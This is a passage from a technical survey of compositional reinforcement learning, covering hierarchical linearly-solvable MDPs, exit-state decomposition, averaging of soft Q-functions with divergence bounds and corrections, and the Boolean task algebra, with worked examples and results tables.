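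Each task's linear equation is exact, but the hierarchy as a whole is not guaranteed to be globally optimal. One reason is that the top task's value includes the KL costs of all the tasks below it. Some of these costs do not exist in the original problem. For example, if a state offers four subtasks and one idle move, committing to one subtask adds a KL cost of $\log 5$, about 1.6, at $\lambda = 1$.

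Jonsson and Gómez note that a lower temperature reduces the weight of these terms. But it also spreads the desirabilities over a wider range, since $z = \exp(V/\lambda)$. On 50-by-50 grids, they needed a convergence threshold of about $10^{-300}$, close to the smallest number that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent at full precision.

### Stacks of multitask modules

Saxe and colleagues build a hierarchy from the multitask modules of the previous section, each of which solves new tasks by mixing stored solutions. The designer adds subtask states to a module, such as one location in each room. These become the states of a smaller module one level up. The smaller module's passive dynamics are the probabilities that the uncontrolled lower level, starting from one subtask state, reaches each of the others next.

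The agent acts in the lowest module. When it enters a subtask state, no real time passes, but control moves to the level above. That level has its own optimal controller $u$ and passive dynamics $p$ and sets the reward of each subtask state $s'$ in the level below according to

$$r(s') \propto u(s'|s) - p(s'|s).$$

Subtask states receive positive rewards if the higher controller makes them more likely and negative rewards if it makes them less likely. The lower module then fits mixing weights to these rewards and computes its controller. If two rooms are equally good, both can receive a reward at once, and the agent can pursue either without committing to one.

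The main benefit is speed when there are many tasks to learn. Saxe and colleagues consider a ring of $N$ states in which each state is the goal of one task. Information about a goal spreads by only about one state per iteration, so a single module needs on the order of $N$ iterations per task and $N^2$ in all. In a stack with a subtask at every $M$th state of each level, no module has to plan further than $M$ states. Over $D$ levels, the total is

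$$N(M+1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{M^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{M^{D-1}}\right),$$

which grows as $N\log N$ when $M = \log N$. For 256 states and $M = 4$, the sum is 1,700, compared with $N^2 = 65{,}536$ for a single module, leaving constant factors aside. The count assumes that the higher levels already sequence the subtasks correctly. For one task alone, the stack has no such advantage, because a single module needs only about $N$ iterations.

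Saxe and colleagues also simulated a robot looking for the nearer of two charging stations in an office building. The robot already had a policy for reaching each room. They compared a stack with an options agent, which had to learn by Q-learning which room policy to run from each state. Averaged over 20 runs, the stack produced short paths much earlier in training. The test suits composition because "reach A or B" is the kind of task that LMDP solutions can express, and the options agent could not mix its policies.

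Within one module, the composed controller is optimal for the rewards it receives, as long as they lie in the span of the component tasks. But the rule that sets those rewards does not follow from the Bellman equation of the full problem. For example, if the higher controller leaves its passive dynamics unchanged, every subtask state receives a reward of zero, whether the final goal is near or far. The lower module then cannot correctly compare a subtask state with one of its own exits. The hierarchy therefore does not guarantee a global optimum.

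The designer also has to choose the subtask states, though the matrix factorisation of Earle and colleagues can do this automatically, one level at a time. In their grid of nested rooms, the subtasks corresponded to the 16 rooms at the first level and the four quadrants at the second. The researchers still set by hand how often the agent moves up to a higher level.

### Solving only for the exits

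In *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2022) keep the global optimum by decomposing the value function instead of the policy. They divide the interior states into parts and treat each part as a first-exit problem. A part's exits are all the states outside it that the system can reach in one step from inside it, whether or not the full task ends there.

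If the optimal desirability of every exit from a part were known, solving the part with those boundary values would give the optimal desirability of every state inside it, because the linear Bellman equation inside the part is the same as in the full problem. But the exit values depend on the neighbouring parts, which in turn depend on this one.

Composition turns this circular dependence into a small system of linear equations. Each part has one component task per exit, like the library in the previous section. If $z_k$ is the solution for exit $\tau_k$, then every state $s$ in the part satisfies

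$$z(s) = \sum_k z(\tau_k)\,z_k(s).$$

An exit of one part is either a boundary state of the full task, where $z$ is known, or an interior state of another part, where the same formula applies. Writing the formula for all the exits gives the exit-state equation

$$z_E = H z_E,$$

where $z_E$ lists the desirabilities of the exits and $H$ contains the component solutions evaluated there. The values at the boundary of the full task stay fixed.

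A corridor with states 0 to 8 shows how this works. The state cost is zero, the passive dynamics step left or right with equal probability, and the task must end at state 0, so $z(0) = 1$ and $z(8) = 0$. Split the corridor at state 4 into the parts $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4\}$ and $\{5,6,7\}$. The left part has exits 0 and 4, and its component solutions are the familiar straight lines $1 - x/4$ and $x/4$. The right part has the same solutions, shifted by four states. Therefore

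$$z(3) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 z(4), \qquad z(5) = \tfrac34 z(4).$$

State 4 has exits 3 and 5, each with a component value of one half, so

$$z(4) = \tfrac12 z(3) + \tfrac12 z(5) = \tfrac18 + \tfrac34 z(4).$$

The solution is $z(4) = \tfrac12$, which is exact because the solution of the whole corridor is $z(x) = 1 - x/8$. All other values follow from the component formula. At state 2, for example, $z = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, so the cost-to-go is 0.288.

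A hierarchy that chose between subtasks would do worse than the optimal controller from state 2. Reaching state 0 without entering state 4 has a cost of 0.693. Going to state 4 first also has a cost of 0.693, and finishing from there adds at least another 0.693. The optimal controller has a lower cost because it can let the system drift into state 4 and back, without using effort to force or prevent it.

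The agent in this design computes its policy directly from $z$, by the same formula as in any LMDP, and never selects a subtask. There is therefore no higher-level policy whose environment would change as the subtask solutions change during learning.

Infante and colleagues prove that the exit-state equation has only one solution. The component formula extends any solution to all the interior states, and the extended function satisfies the Bellman equation of the full problem, which has a unique solution. They assume a positive cost in every interior state. The corridor's interior states have no such cost, but its passive walk always reaches an exit eventually, which also makes the solution unique.

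The guarantee holds for any division of the states, as long as each part's list of exits is complete. Splitting the corridor into $\{1,2,3,4\}$ and $\{5,6,7\}$ gives $z(4) = \tfrac15 + \tfrac45 z(5)$ and $z(5) = \tfrac34 z(4)$, so again $z(4) = \tfrac12$. A poor division increases the computation needed without making the solution worse.

### When the exits save work

The savings depend on how many parts are equivalent, meaning that a one-to-one matching of their states preserves the transition probabilities and costs. Equivalent parts can share one set of component solutions. If a part lacks one of the exits, that exit's desirability is set to zero.

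Infante and colleagues use a grid of identical rooms joined by doorways, with one goal state. Each room needs at most five components, one for each of the four doors and one for the goal. The table shows the results of their formula for grids of different sizes.

| Rooms | Cells per room | Interior states | Values the hierarchy stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 25 | 100 | 134 |
| 3 × 3 | 25 | 225 | 150 |
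| 5 × 5 | 9 | 225 | 126 |
| 8 × 8 | 25 | 1,600 | 350 |
| 10 × 10 | 25 | 2,500 | 486 |

The hierarchy stores more values than there are states when there are four rooms, but about a fifth as many when there are 100. One iteration over all the equations for 100 rooms takes about 2,305 operations, compared with 10,000 for the undivided problem, and the component tasks can run in parallel. Adding another identical room requires new exit values but no new components. If all 100 rooms had different layouts, the components alone would require storing more than 9,000 values.

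Infante and colleagues also compared learning speeds on three of these grids and on taxi problems with 408 and 1,608 states. Their agent learned the component solutions by Z-learning while updating its exit estimates. In every configuration, it needed fewer samples than both ordinary Z-learning and an options agent. The options agent received the same subtasks and had deterministic actions, which should have helped it. But its subtasks performed badly early in training, so the higher level assigned them low values that took a long time to correct.

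Updating the exits of all equivalent rooms at once gave the fastest learning, with the largest advantage on the 8-by-8 grid. These results are also shown as curves averaged over four runs, and the errors cover only the exit states.

### Tasks that never end

Many tasks repeat indefinitely, such as a taxi service that picks up a new passenger after each delivery. Todorov's composition theorem does not apply to them directly because they have no boundary, but dividing the state space gives each part one. *Hierarchical Average-Reward Linearly-solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Infante, Jonsson and Gómez, 2024) uses these boundaries to extend the exit-state method to tasks where the goal is to maximise the average reward per step.

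The best achievable average, $\rho$, is called the gain. It enters the linear equation as a constant charge on every step:

$$z(s) = \exp((r(s) - \rho)/\lambda)\,E_p[z(s')].$$

The components depend on the unknown $\rho$, so the method finds $\rho$ by binary search on $\Gamma = \exp(\rho/\lambda)$, starting from the interval between 0 and 1. For each guess, it solves the components and the exit-state equation, with the desirability of one reference state fixed at 1. It then checks the linear equation at that state. If the left-hand side, multiplied by the guessed $\Gamma$, is larger than $\exp(r/\lambda)\,E_p[z]$, the guess was too high.

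Infante and colleagues prove that this search converges to the global optimum if the system can get from any state to any other and every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. But the search has to solve the components again for every guess, and finding $\Gamma$ to within one millionth takes 20 rounds.

A second version learns the components, the exit values and the gain together from experience. In tests on rooms and taxi problems, it reached a given error sooner than learning without a hierarchy. Infante and colleagues describe the difference as one or several orders of magnitude. In the taxi problems, the error rose before it fell, probably because early estimates of the gain oscillated and disturbed the component solutions. Infante and colleagues have no proof that this version converges.

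*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) also builds a global average-reward solution from solutions to smaller problems, but for ordinary MDPs. Their Bellman equation is nonlinear, so the method cannot add the smaller solutions together. Instead, it sorts the smaller problems into three groups to determine which of their solutions can be part of the global one.

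## What happens when both goals must be met at once?

A robot arm that stacks blocks beside an obstacle has to finish the stack and avoid a collision. Soft-maximum composition does not describe this task, because it rewards an ending that suits either goal. For example, suppose one task gives a final reward of 0 for a finished stack and $-10$ for an unfinished one, and another gives 0 for a clean run and $-10$ for a collision. With a temperature of 1 and weights of one half, the two ways of combining these rewards give:

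| Ending | Soft maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stack finished, collision | $-0.69$ | $-5$ |
| Stack unfinished, no collision | $-0.69$ | $-5$ |
| Stack finished, no collision | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can choose among these endings and its reference policy gives them equal probability, the agent meets both goals 50% of the time under the soft maximum and 98.7% under the average.

Haarnoja and colleagues therefore use averaging composition. A robot with ten skills may need any of 1,023 combinations of them, far too many to train one by one. For two tasks, the averaged Q-function is

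$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \tfrac12\big(Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)\big).$$

The resulting policy $\pi_\Sigma$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_1\pi_2}$, the geometric mean of the component policies. An action that is very unlikely under either component policy is therefore unlikely under $\pi_\Sigma$. Soft-maximum composition mixes the policies instead, so an action that is likely under one policy can remain likely even if its probability under the other is almost zero.

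An average still only approximates "and", because a large reward for one goal can outweigh a penalty for the other. The next section covers sets of goals for which "and" has an exact rule.

### Why the averaged values are too high

For any fixed policy, the entropy-regularized value in the averaged task is exactly the average of its values in the two component tasks, because the expected rewards average in the same way and the entropy term is the same in all three tasks.

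Optimal values are different because each task has its own optimal policy. The optimal policy for the averaged task has a value of at most $Q_1$ in task 1 and at most $Q_2$ in task 2. Its value in the averaged task, $Q_C$, is therefore at most the average, $Q_\Sigma$, at every state and action.

The earlier three-door example shows how large the overestimate can be. The doors have rewards of 0, $-3$ and $-10$ in task A and the reverse in task B. At a temperature of 1, with a reference policy that picks each door equally often, the state in front of the doors has a value of $-1.05$ in each task. One step further back, the averaged Q-value is therefore $-1.05$, while the true value is $-3.86$.

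The gap of 2.81 depends only on how far the component policies disagree in front of the doors. Averaging the Q-values there and taking the soft maximum gives

$$V_\Sigma(s) = \tfrac12\big(V_1(s)+V_2(s)\big) + \tau\log\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_1(a|s)\,\pi_2(a|s)}.$$

The sum on the right measures the overlap between the policies. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no action in common. Task A's policy picks the left, middle and right doors with probabilities 0.953, 0.047 and almost 0, and task B's policy has the same probabilities in reverse order. Their overlap is 0.060, and $-\log 0.060$ is 2.81.

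The Rényi divergence of order one half expresses the same disagreement as

$$D_{1/2}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) = -2\log\sum_a\sqrt{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)}.$$

This is the usual normalisation. The version in the earlier discussion of risk attitudes has an extra factor that makes it twice as large at this order.

### How large the error can become

In a longer task, disagreement can recur at every step. Haarnoja and colleagues prove for a temperature of 1 that

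$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_C(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_\Sigma(s,a) - C^*(s,a),$$

where $C^*$ is the fixed point of

$$C(s,a) = \gamma E_{s'}\Big[D_{1/2}\big(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s')\big) + \max_{a'}C(s',a')\Big].$$

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with the divergence in place of the reward, so $C^*$ is the largest discounted sum of divergences that any sequence of choices could produce. The published proof holds with only half of $D_{1/2}$ in this recursion, so the stated bound is valid but twice as wide as necessary. In front of the doors, half the divergence gives the exact gap of 2.81, and the full divergence gives 5.62.

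An overestimated value does not by itself say how badly the robot will act. For that, Haarnoja and colleagues bound the value of the averaged policy in the averaged task:

$$Q_C^{\pi_\Sigma}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_C(s,a) - D^*(s,a),$$

where $D^*$ is the fixed point of

$$D(s,a) = \gamma E_{s'}\,E_{a'\sim\pi_\Sigma}\big[C^*(s',a') + D(s',a')\big].$$

The recursion adds up the possible overestimate $C^*$ along the path that the averaged policy follows. The bound is zero if the component policies agree in every state that path can reach, and in every state that other actions could reach from there.

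Policies with high entropy spread their probability over many actions, so they overlap more and the bound is smaller. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that maximum-entropy policies should compose better than deterministic ones, whose divergence is infinite unless they are identical. In the doors example, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 reduces the gap from 2.81 to 0.76. But the optimal policy for the averaged task then picks the middle door with a probability of 38 per cent, down from 79 per cent.

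The error can stay finite even as the divergence becomes infinite, because the divergence is multiplied by the temperature. In the doors example, as the temperature falls towards zero, the divergence grows without limit, but the product approaches a finite value and the gap approaches 3.

Haarnoja and colleagues say the regret bound is probably quite loose. One reason is that $C^*$ assumes the worst action at every step, and another is that $D^*$ adds up $C^*$, which is already a sum over the future. Suppose half the divergence is 0.1 in every state and $\gamma = 0.99$. Even with the smaller constant from the proof, $C^*$ is 9.9 and $D^*$ is 980. The actual loss is zero, because $Q_\Sigma$ is too high by the same 9.9 everywhere, and adding a constant to every Q-value leaves the policy unchanged. Averaging harms the policy only when some actions lead to more disagreement than others.

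### Pushing a cylinder and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues tested averaging with soft Q-learning, a deep-learning method that trains one network to estimate the soft Q-function and another to draw actions from the resulting policy. In one task, a simulated planar arm pushed a cylinder to a line at a given $x$ position. In another, it pushed the cylinder to a line at a given $y$ position. The combined task was to push it to the point where the lines cross.

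They repeated the test with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and normalized advantage functions (NAF), two methods that have no entropy term and learn one best action per state. NAF also restricts the Q-function to a quadratic function of the action. The table shows the mean final distance from the target.

| Target | Training | Soft Q-learning | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | Direct | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
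| Bottom left | Merged | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | Direct | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Bottom middle | Merged | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | Direct | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Bottom right | Merged | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

With soft Q-learning, the merged policies came at least as close to the target as the policies trained directly on it. The differences are small compared with the reported spreads, which reach 0.17. Merging required training a network to draw actions from $Q_\Sigma$, but this used only data from the component tasks and took almost no time compared with learning the task from scratch. Training a new Q-function on the same data did not converge in a reasonable time.

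The bound does not explain why the deterministic DDPG policies also merged well. They may have done so partly because the tasks were easy to combine. A reward for reaching an $x$ position does not depend on $y$, so the two Q-functions rarely conflict, even if each deterministic policy settles on one arbitrary final position. NAF's results were erratic, with the smallest error in the table at one target and the largest at another.

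The physical test used a Sawyer robot, an arm with seven joints. Soft Q-learning learned to stack one Lego block on another in under two hours, and the final policy succeeded in all of 20 trials without an obstacle. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a separate policy to avoid a fixed obstacle while moving towards the target block. They then ran each policy 10 times with the obstacle in place:

- The avoidance policy brought the block close to the target but never completed the stack.
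- The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and completed the stack in 30 per cent of trials.
- The combined policy avoided the obstacle and completed the stack in every trial.

The improvement over either component is large, but ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70 per cent. The avoidance task also rewarded movement towards the block, so the two component policies already shared part of their goal. The experiment used one obstacle in one position, so it does not show that averaging preserves safety in general. Policies that are each safe can combine into an unsafe one, as a later section describes.

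### Learning the gap exactly

Averaging fails badly when both component policies lead to the same region but to different spots within it. Suppose a robot can go to a corner with two spots or to a separate compromise location. One spot gives a reward of 1 in task 1 and 0 in task 2, and the other gives the reverse. The compromise gives 0.75 in both. In the averaged task, each spot is worth 0.5, so the robot should choose the compromise.

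At a temperature of 0.1, however, entering the corner has a value of 0.93 in each task, because the robot can then pick the spot that suits that task. The averaged Q-function is therefore highest for the corner, and the robot goes there 86 per cent of the time, compared with only 8 per cent under the optimal policy.

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, learn how much the average overestimates and subtract it. For a task with reward $b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,r_2$, where $b$ lies between 0 and 1, they prove that

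$$Q_b(s,a) = b\,Q_1(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2(s,a) - C_b(s,a),$$

where $C_b$ is the fixed point of

$$C_b(s,a) = -\tau\gamma E_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'|s')^b\,\pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b}\exp\big(-C_b(s',a')/\tau\big)\Big].$$

Hunt and colleagues use the same method that Haarnoja and colleagues used to prove their bound. The proof starts with the weighted average as an estimate of the new task's Q-function and applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly. After each step, the new estimate is again the weighted average minus a correction. Haarnoja and colleagues replaced this correction with its largest value over all actions, which turned the equation into a bound. Hunt and colleagues keep the correction for each action inside the sum, so their result is exact. It holds for random transitions and for rewards that differ in any state, two cases that the soft-maximum theorem excludes.

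In the corner example, the correction is 0.43 for entering the corner and zero for going to the compromise. Subtracting it gives the correct values of 0.5 and 0.75.

Hunt and colleagues compared divergence correction with plain averaging, generalized policy improvement (GPI) with an entropy term (covered in a later section), and a conditional Q-function. The conditional Q-function is a single network that takes $b$ as an input and learns the whole family of tasks directly. Most of the tests had the structure of the corner example, with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) at two places and (0.75, 0.75) at a third.

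| Test | Averaging | GPI | Conditional Q | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, goals left and right | Poor | Good | Not shown | Optimal |
| Grid, goals left and up | Good | Misses part of the reward | Not shown | Optimal |
| Grid with a compromise | Poor | Poor | Not shown | Optimal |
| Point mass with a compromise | Poor | Intermediate | Good | Good |
| Five-joint planar arm with a compromise | Mostly one goal | Mostly one goal | Reaches compromise | Best |
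| Four-legged "ant" with a compromise | Misses compromise | Good | Misses compromise | Good |

The grid results confirm the theorem in a setting where every quantity can be computed exactly. They also show that averaging fails when the goals lie in opposite directions, while GPI does poorly when the best policy for the new task resembles none of the stored ones. In a further test, the ant had two goals that allowed no compromise. Averaging left it between them, while divergence correction did as well as GPI.

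The continuous tests rely on learned networks, so the theorem no longer guarantees an optimal result. Each test had only three to five training runs. For the planar arm and a jumping ball, Hunt and colleagues also had to train an extra policy to reach the compromise location. They used this policy only to collect data, but without it the robots would not have explored that area well enough. The correction can't be accurate where the training data doesn't cover, and the best solution to a combined task may lie there.

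### What the correction costs

Learning the correction $C_b$ is roughly as hard as learning a new Q-function. When values are stored in a table and updates are exact, learning $C_b$ from zero gives the same estimates at every step as solving the new task starting from the weighted average.

The equation for $C_b$ contains the component policies and the transitions but no rewards. An agent can therefore learn this correction from old experience without recording the reward each step would have received in the other tasks. GPI with successor features and the conditional Q-function both need those rewards. The agent can also learn $C_b$ for all values of $b$ from the same data, and then switch between trade-offs without further training.

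Each pair of tasks needs its own correction, so ten tasks require 45 corrections. The theorem extends to $N$ tasks by replacing $\pi_1^b\pi_2^{1-b}$ with the product of all $N$ policies, each raised to the power of its weight. The correction then depends on all the weights, and a network has to learn it over an $(N-1)$-dimensional space. Hunt and colleagues suggest that GPI may be more practical for large $N$.

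They also tried a cheaper version that learns the correction only at $b = \tfrac12$ and estimates the rest as

$$C_b \approx 4b(1-b)\,C_{1/2}.$$

This formula is exact if both policies are Gaussian with the same variance in each state and the correction doesn't depend on the action. A correction that met the second condition couldn't help choose between actions, but the estimate still captures differences between actions because it learns $C_{1/2}$ without either assumption. The estimate performed almost as well as the full correction except on the point mass, where it did well once the researchers stopped its Q-values from falling below those of GPI, which are a lower bound on the true values.

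Continuous actions require extra computation because there is no simple way to draw an action from a newly composed Q-function. Haarnoja and colleagues train a new network for each combination. Hunt and colleagues avoid this training by drawing 1,000 candidate actions at each decision and weighting them by their composed Q-values. Some candidates come from approximations of the component policies and of their product. Others come from a uniform distribution, in case the best action is unlikely under all of these.

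### Corrections for other combinations

A user may want a combination other than a weighted average, such as the smaller of two rewards at each step. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extend the correction to any bounded function $f$ of the component rewards. They apply $f$ to the stored Q-functions and learn the remaining error:

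$$Q_f(s,a) = f\big(Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_M(s,a)\big) + K(s,a).$$

The correction $K$ is the optimal soft Q-function of the corrective task described earlier, which has reward $\Delta$ and uses the policy derived from the guess, $\pi_f$, as its reference policy. An agent can therefore learn $K$ with any algorithm for soft Q-functions, and the optimal policy for the corrective task is also optimal for the composite task.

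For an average of two tasks, $K$ is equal to $-C_{1/2}$, and the corrective reward becomes

$$\Delta(s,a) = -\tfrac12\gamma\tau\,E_{s'}\big[D_{1/2}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\big].$$

The corrective agent starts from the averaged policy and incurs a penalty for entering states where the component policies disagree. In the corner example, this penalty steers it towards the compromise.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested the method in a small spiral maze. One task rewarded reaching the left wall, and the other rewarded reaching the bottom wall. They combined the rewards by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". In the "or" test, $K$ converged much faster than a Q-function learned directly, and even the uncorrected guess was close to optimal. These computations used a known model and a table of values, so they do not show how well a neural network would learn $K$ from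 experience.

The same paper gives a correction for changed dynamics, such as a maze floor that has become more slippery. In this case, the corrective reward is the old value function's average over next states under the new dynamics minus its average under the old dynamics, multiplied by the discount factor.

In *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, Adamczyk and colleagues derive a similar correction without an entropy term. With $V_f(s) = \max_a f(Q_1(s,a),\dots,Q_M(s,a))$, the composite Q-function is $V_f(s)$ plus the optimal Q-function of a task with reward

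$$f(r_1,\dots,r_M) + \gamma E[V_f(s')] - V_f(s).$$

Haarnoja and colleagues wrote that no guarantee was possible for averaged Q-functions in conventional reinforcement learning. This result shows that an exact correction exists in that setting too, although an agent still has to learn it.

### Bounds without learning a correction

Some information about the composite task is available before any further training. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* lists combinations for which the stored solutions give a bound on one side at no extra cost, with or without an entropy term:

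| Combination of rewards | Bound on the composite Q-function |
|---|---|
| Minimum ("and") | At most $\min_k Q_k$ |
| Maximum ("or") | At least $\max_k Q_k$ |
| Weighted average | At most the weighted average of the $Q_k$ |
| Negation ("not") | At least $-Q$ |

The first two follow from comparing rewards. The minimum of the component rewards is never greater than any single component's reward, so the optimal value under the minimum is at most that component's optimal value. The maximum is never less than any component's reward, so each component's optimal policy achieves at least its original value under the maximum. The bound on the other side requires learning another function, as $C^*$ does.

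The double-sided bounds of Adamczyk and colleagues avoid that by using only the extremes of $\Delta$. For averaged Q-functions, let $d(s,a) = -\Delta(s,a)$ be the penalty for disagreement at the next state. Their bounds then become

$$Q_\Sigma - d - \frac{\gamma\sup d}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; Q_C \;\le\; Q_\Sigma - d - \frac{\gamma\inf d}{1-\gamma}.$$

If half the divergence is 0.1 in every state, with $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ as before, both sides of the double-sided bounds equal $Q_\Sigma - 9.9$, which is the exact value. The bounds of Haarnoja and colleagues leave a range of at least 9.9 in this case. But if some actions lead to states with no disagreement and others to states where half the divergence is 0.1, the double-sided bounds are 9.8 apart. They are therefore informative only when disagreement varies little.

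The accuracy of the plain average also depends on how the rewards are distributed. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function* includes a test on empty grids of 36 and 100 cells, with random rewards in some cells and 1,000 runs per setting. The averaged Q-function was closer to the true one when few cells gave rewards, and became a poor approximation at a particular higher density. In a separate maze test with random slips, the bounds were tighter when actions nearly always had their intended effect.

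Clipping Q-values to the bounds during training can also make learning more efficient, as it did in a grid test of an "or" task averaged over 50 trials. Adding a penalty for bound violations to the training loss removed them fastest. Applying the bound only when choosing actions also gave high rewards, but the Q-values remained wrong. Either stored policy already solves an "or" task, so high rewards on one are weak evidence that the agent has learned the composite values. An "and" task would be a harder test, because neither stored policy may be able to solve it.

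## Can tasks be combined with and, or and not?

Averaging rewards only approximates "and", but an exact rule exists when each task is defined by a set of acceptable endings. For example, a robot's "blue" task might end with collecting any blue object, and its "square" task with collecting any square one. The "blue and square" task then accepts only the endings that both tasks accept. In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Geraud Nangue Tasse, Steven James and Benjamin Rosman show how to solve any "and", "or" and "not" combination of such tasks using only stored solutions.

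Their conditions are the same as those of the soft-maximum theorem, but without the entropy term: transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting, and tasks differ only in their rewards on a shared absorbing set, whose states are the goals. For tasks to satisfy all the laws of Boolean logic, these rewards must also take just two values, a high one, $r_U$, at the task's desired goals and a low one, $r_\varnothing$, at the others.

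### Why ordinary Q-functions are not enough

Suppose an agent moves through a grid of four rooms with a goal at the centre of each. Each step gives a reward of $-0.1$. Ending at a wanted goal gives 2, and ending at an unwanted one gives $-0.1$. The run ends only when the agent chooses to stay at a goal, so the agent can walk across a goal without stopping. The agent is in the bottom-right room, 2 steps from that room's goal, 6 from the bottom-left goal, 8 from the top-right and 14 from the top-left.

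The task "top" is to reach either of the two upper goals, and "left" is to reach either of the two goals on the left. From the agent's position, "top" has a value of $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$, obtained by going to the top-right goal, and "left" has a value of $2 - 0.6 = 1.4$, obtained by going to the bottom-left goal. Only the top-left goal satisfies both tasks, and its value is $2 - 1.4 = 0.6$. Moving that goal further away would lower its value without changing the values of "top" and "left", so the value of "top and left" cannot be determined from the two stored values.

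Negation has the same problem. The value of "not left" depends on the goals on the right, but the value of "left" gives no information about them because it reflects only the best goal on the left.

### One value for every goal

The solution is to store an extended Q-function $\bar Q(s,g,a)$, which gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally to end the run at goal $g$. To learn it, the agent replaces the reward for ending at any other goal with a penalty large enough to outweigh the reward lost on the longest detour it might need to reach $g$. In practice, the penalty can be the lowest number that the computer can represent.

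Taking the maximum of $\bar Q$ over all goals recovers the ordinary Q-function. To act, the agent therefore looks for the goal and action with the highest value. It can learn about all goals from the same experience, because after each move it updates the values for every goal it has encountered so far.

Three operators combine extended Q-functions:

$$\bar Q_{A\ \mathrm{or}\ B} = \max(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B), \qquad \bar Q_{A\ \mathrm{and}\ B} = \min(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B),$$
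$$\bar Q_{\mathrm{not}\ A} = \bar Q_U + \bar Q_\varnothing - \bar Q_A.$$

Here $U$ is the universal task, in which every goal is desirable, and $\varnothing$ is the empty task, in which none is. The table shows the results of applying the operators to the four rooms, with the best value in each column in bold.

| Goal | Steps away | Top | Left | Top or left | Top and left | Not left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
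| Top-left | 14 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | $-1.5$ |
| Top-right | 8 | **1.2** | $-0.9$ | 1.2 | $-0.9$ | 1.2 |
| Bottom-left | 6 | $-0.7$ | **1.4** | **1.4** | $-0.7$ | $-0.7$ |
| Bottom-right | 2 | $-0.3$ | $-0.3$ | $-0.3$ | $-0.3$ | **1.8** |

The agent reaches the correct goal in each composite task. It also does so for "not top and not left", where the correct goal is the bottom-right one, which is not a goal of either original task.

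The proof relies on the fact that the best route to a goal is the same in every task, since the tasks have the same rewards along the way. The extended Q-function therefore splits into two parts:

$$\bar Q_A(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_A(g),$$

where $G$ is the sum of the rewards on the way to $g$ and $r_A(g)$ is the reward for ending there. For "or", $\max(G + r_A, G + r_B) = G + \max(r_A, r_B)$, which is the value of a task whose goal rewards are the larger of the two. The same argument works for the minimum. For "not", two copies of $G$ are added and one is subtracted, which leaves $G + r_U + r_\varnothing - r_A$. This swaps the high and low rewards.

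The operators also give exact values for goal rewards between the two extremes, but some laws of logic then fail. For example, if the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, "not" leaves a reward of 1 unchanged, so "A and not A" still gives some reward. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) extends the theory to such tasks.

### Counting base tasks

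*A Boolean Task Algebra* chooses which tasks to learn by giving each goal a binary label and making one base task per digit. In each base task, the desired goals are those whose label has a 1 in that digit's position. Four goals need two digits, which correspond to "top" and "left". Combining the two base tasks gives 16 composite tasks, one for each subset of the four goals. In general, $K$ base tasks can generate up to $2^{2^K}$ composite tasks, while "or" alone gives $2^K - 1$.

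The three researchers confirmed that the composed policies were optimal for all 16 tasks. They also tested composition in a video game with six objects, where neural networks learned two tasks from 84-by-84-pixel images, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Without further training, the agent could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, or objects that were exactly one of the two.

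Six binary digits are enough to label all 40 goals in a version of the four rooms, although the paper's figure caption gives seven base tasks. With "or" alone, an agent would need 40 base tasks, one per goal.

This comparison makes the saving look larger than it is, because each extended Q-function holds a separate set of values, or slice, for each goal. Six base tasks therefore contain 240 slices, and the universal and empty tasks that negation requires add another 80. The 40 single-goal tasks need only 40 ordinary Q-functions, and combining those with "or" covers every non-empty set of goals, about 1.1 trillion. "And" and "not" make it easier to describe a task and to reuse solutions with several goals, but they add no tasks to this collection.

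### Two tasks contain all the others

The table above also shows how redundant the base tasks are. The entries for the top-left goal are either 0.6 or $-1.5$, depending on whether that goal is desirable in the task. Each of the other goals also has only two values.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that this holds for every task in the deterministic setting with two goal rewards. If $g$ is one of a task's desired goals, the task's slice for $g$ is $G + r_U$, the universal task's slice. Otherwise, it is $G + r_\varnothing$, the empty task's slice. An agent that has learned these two tasks can therefore assemble the extended Q-function of any other task by choosing one of their two slices for each goal.

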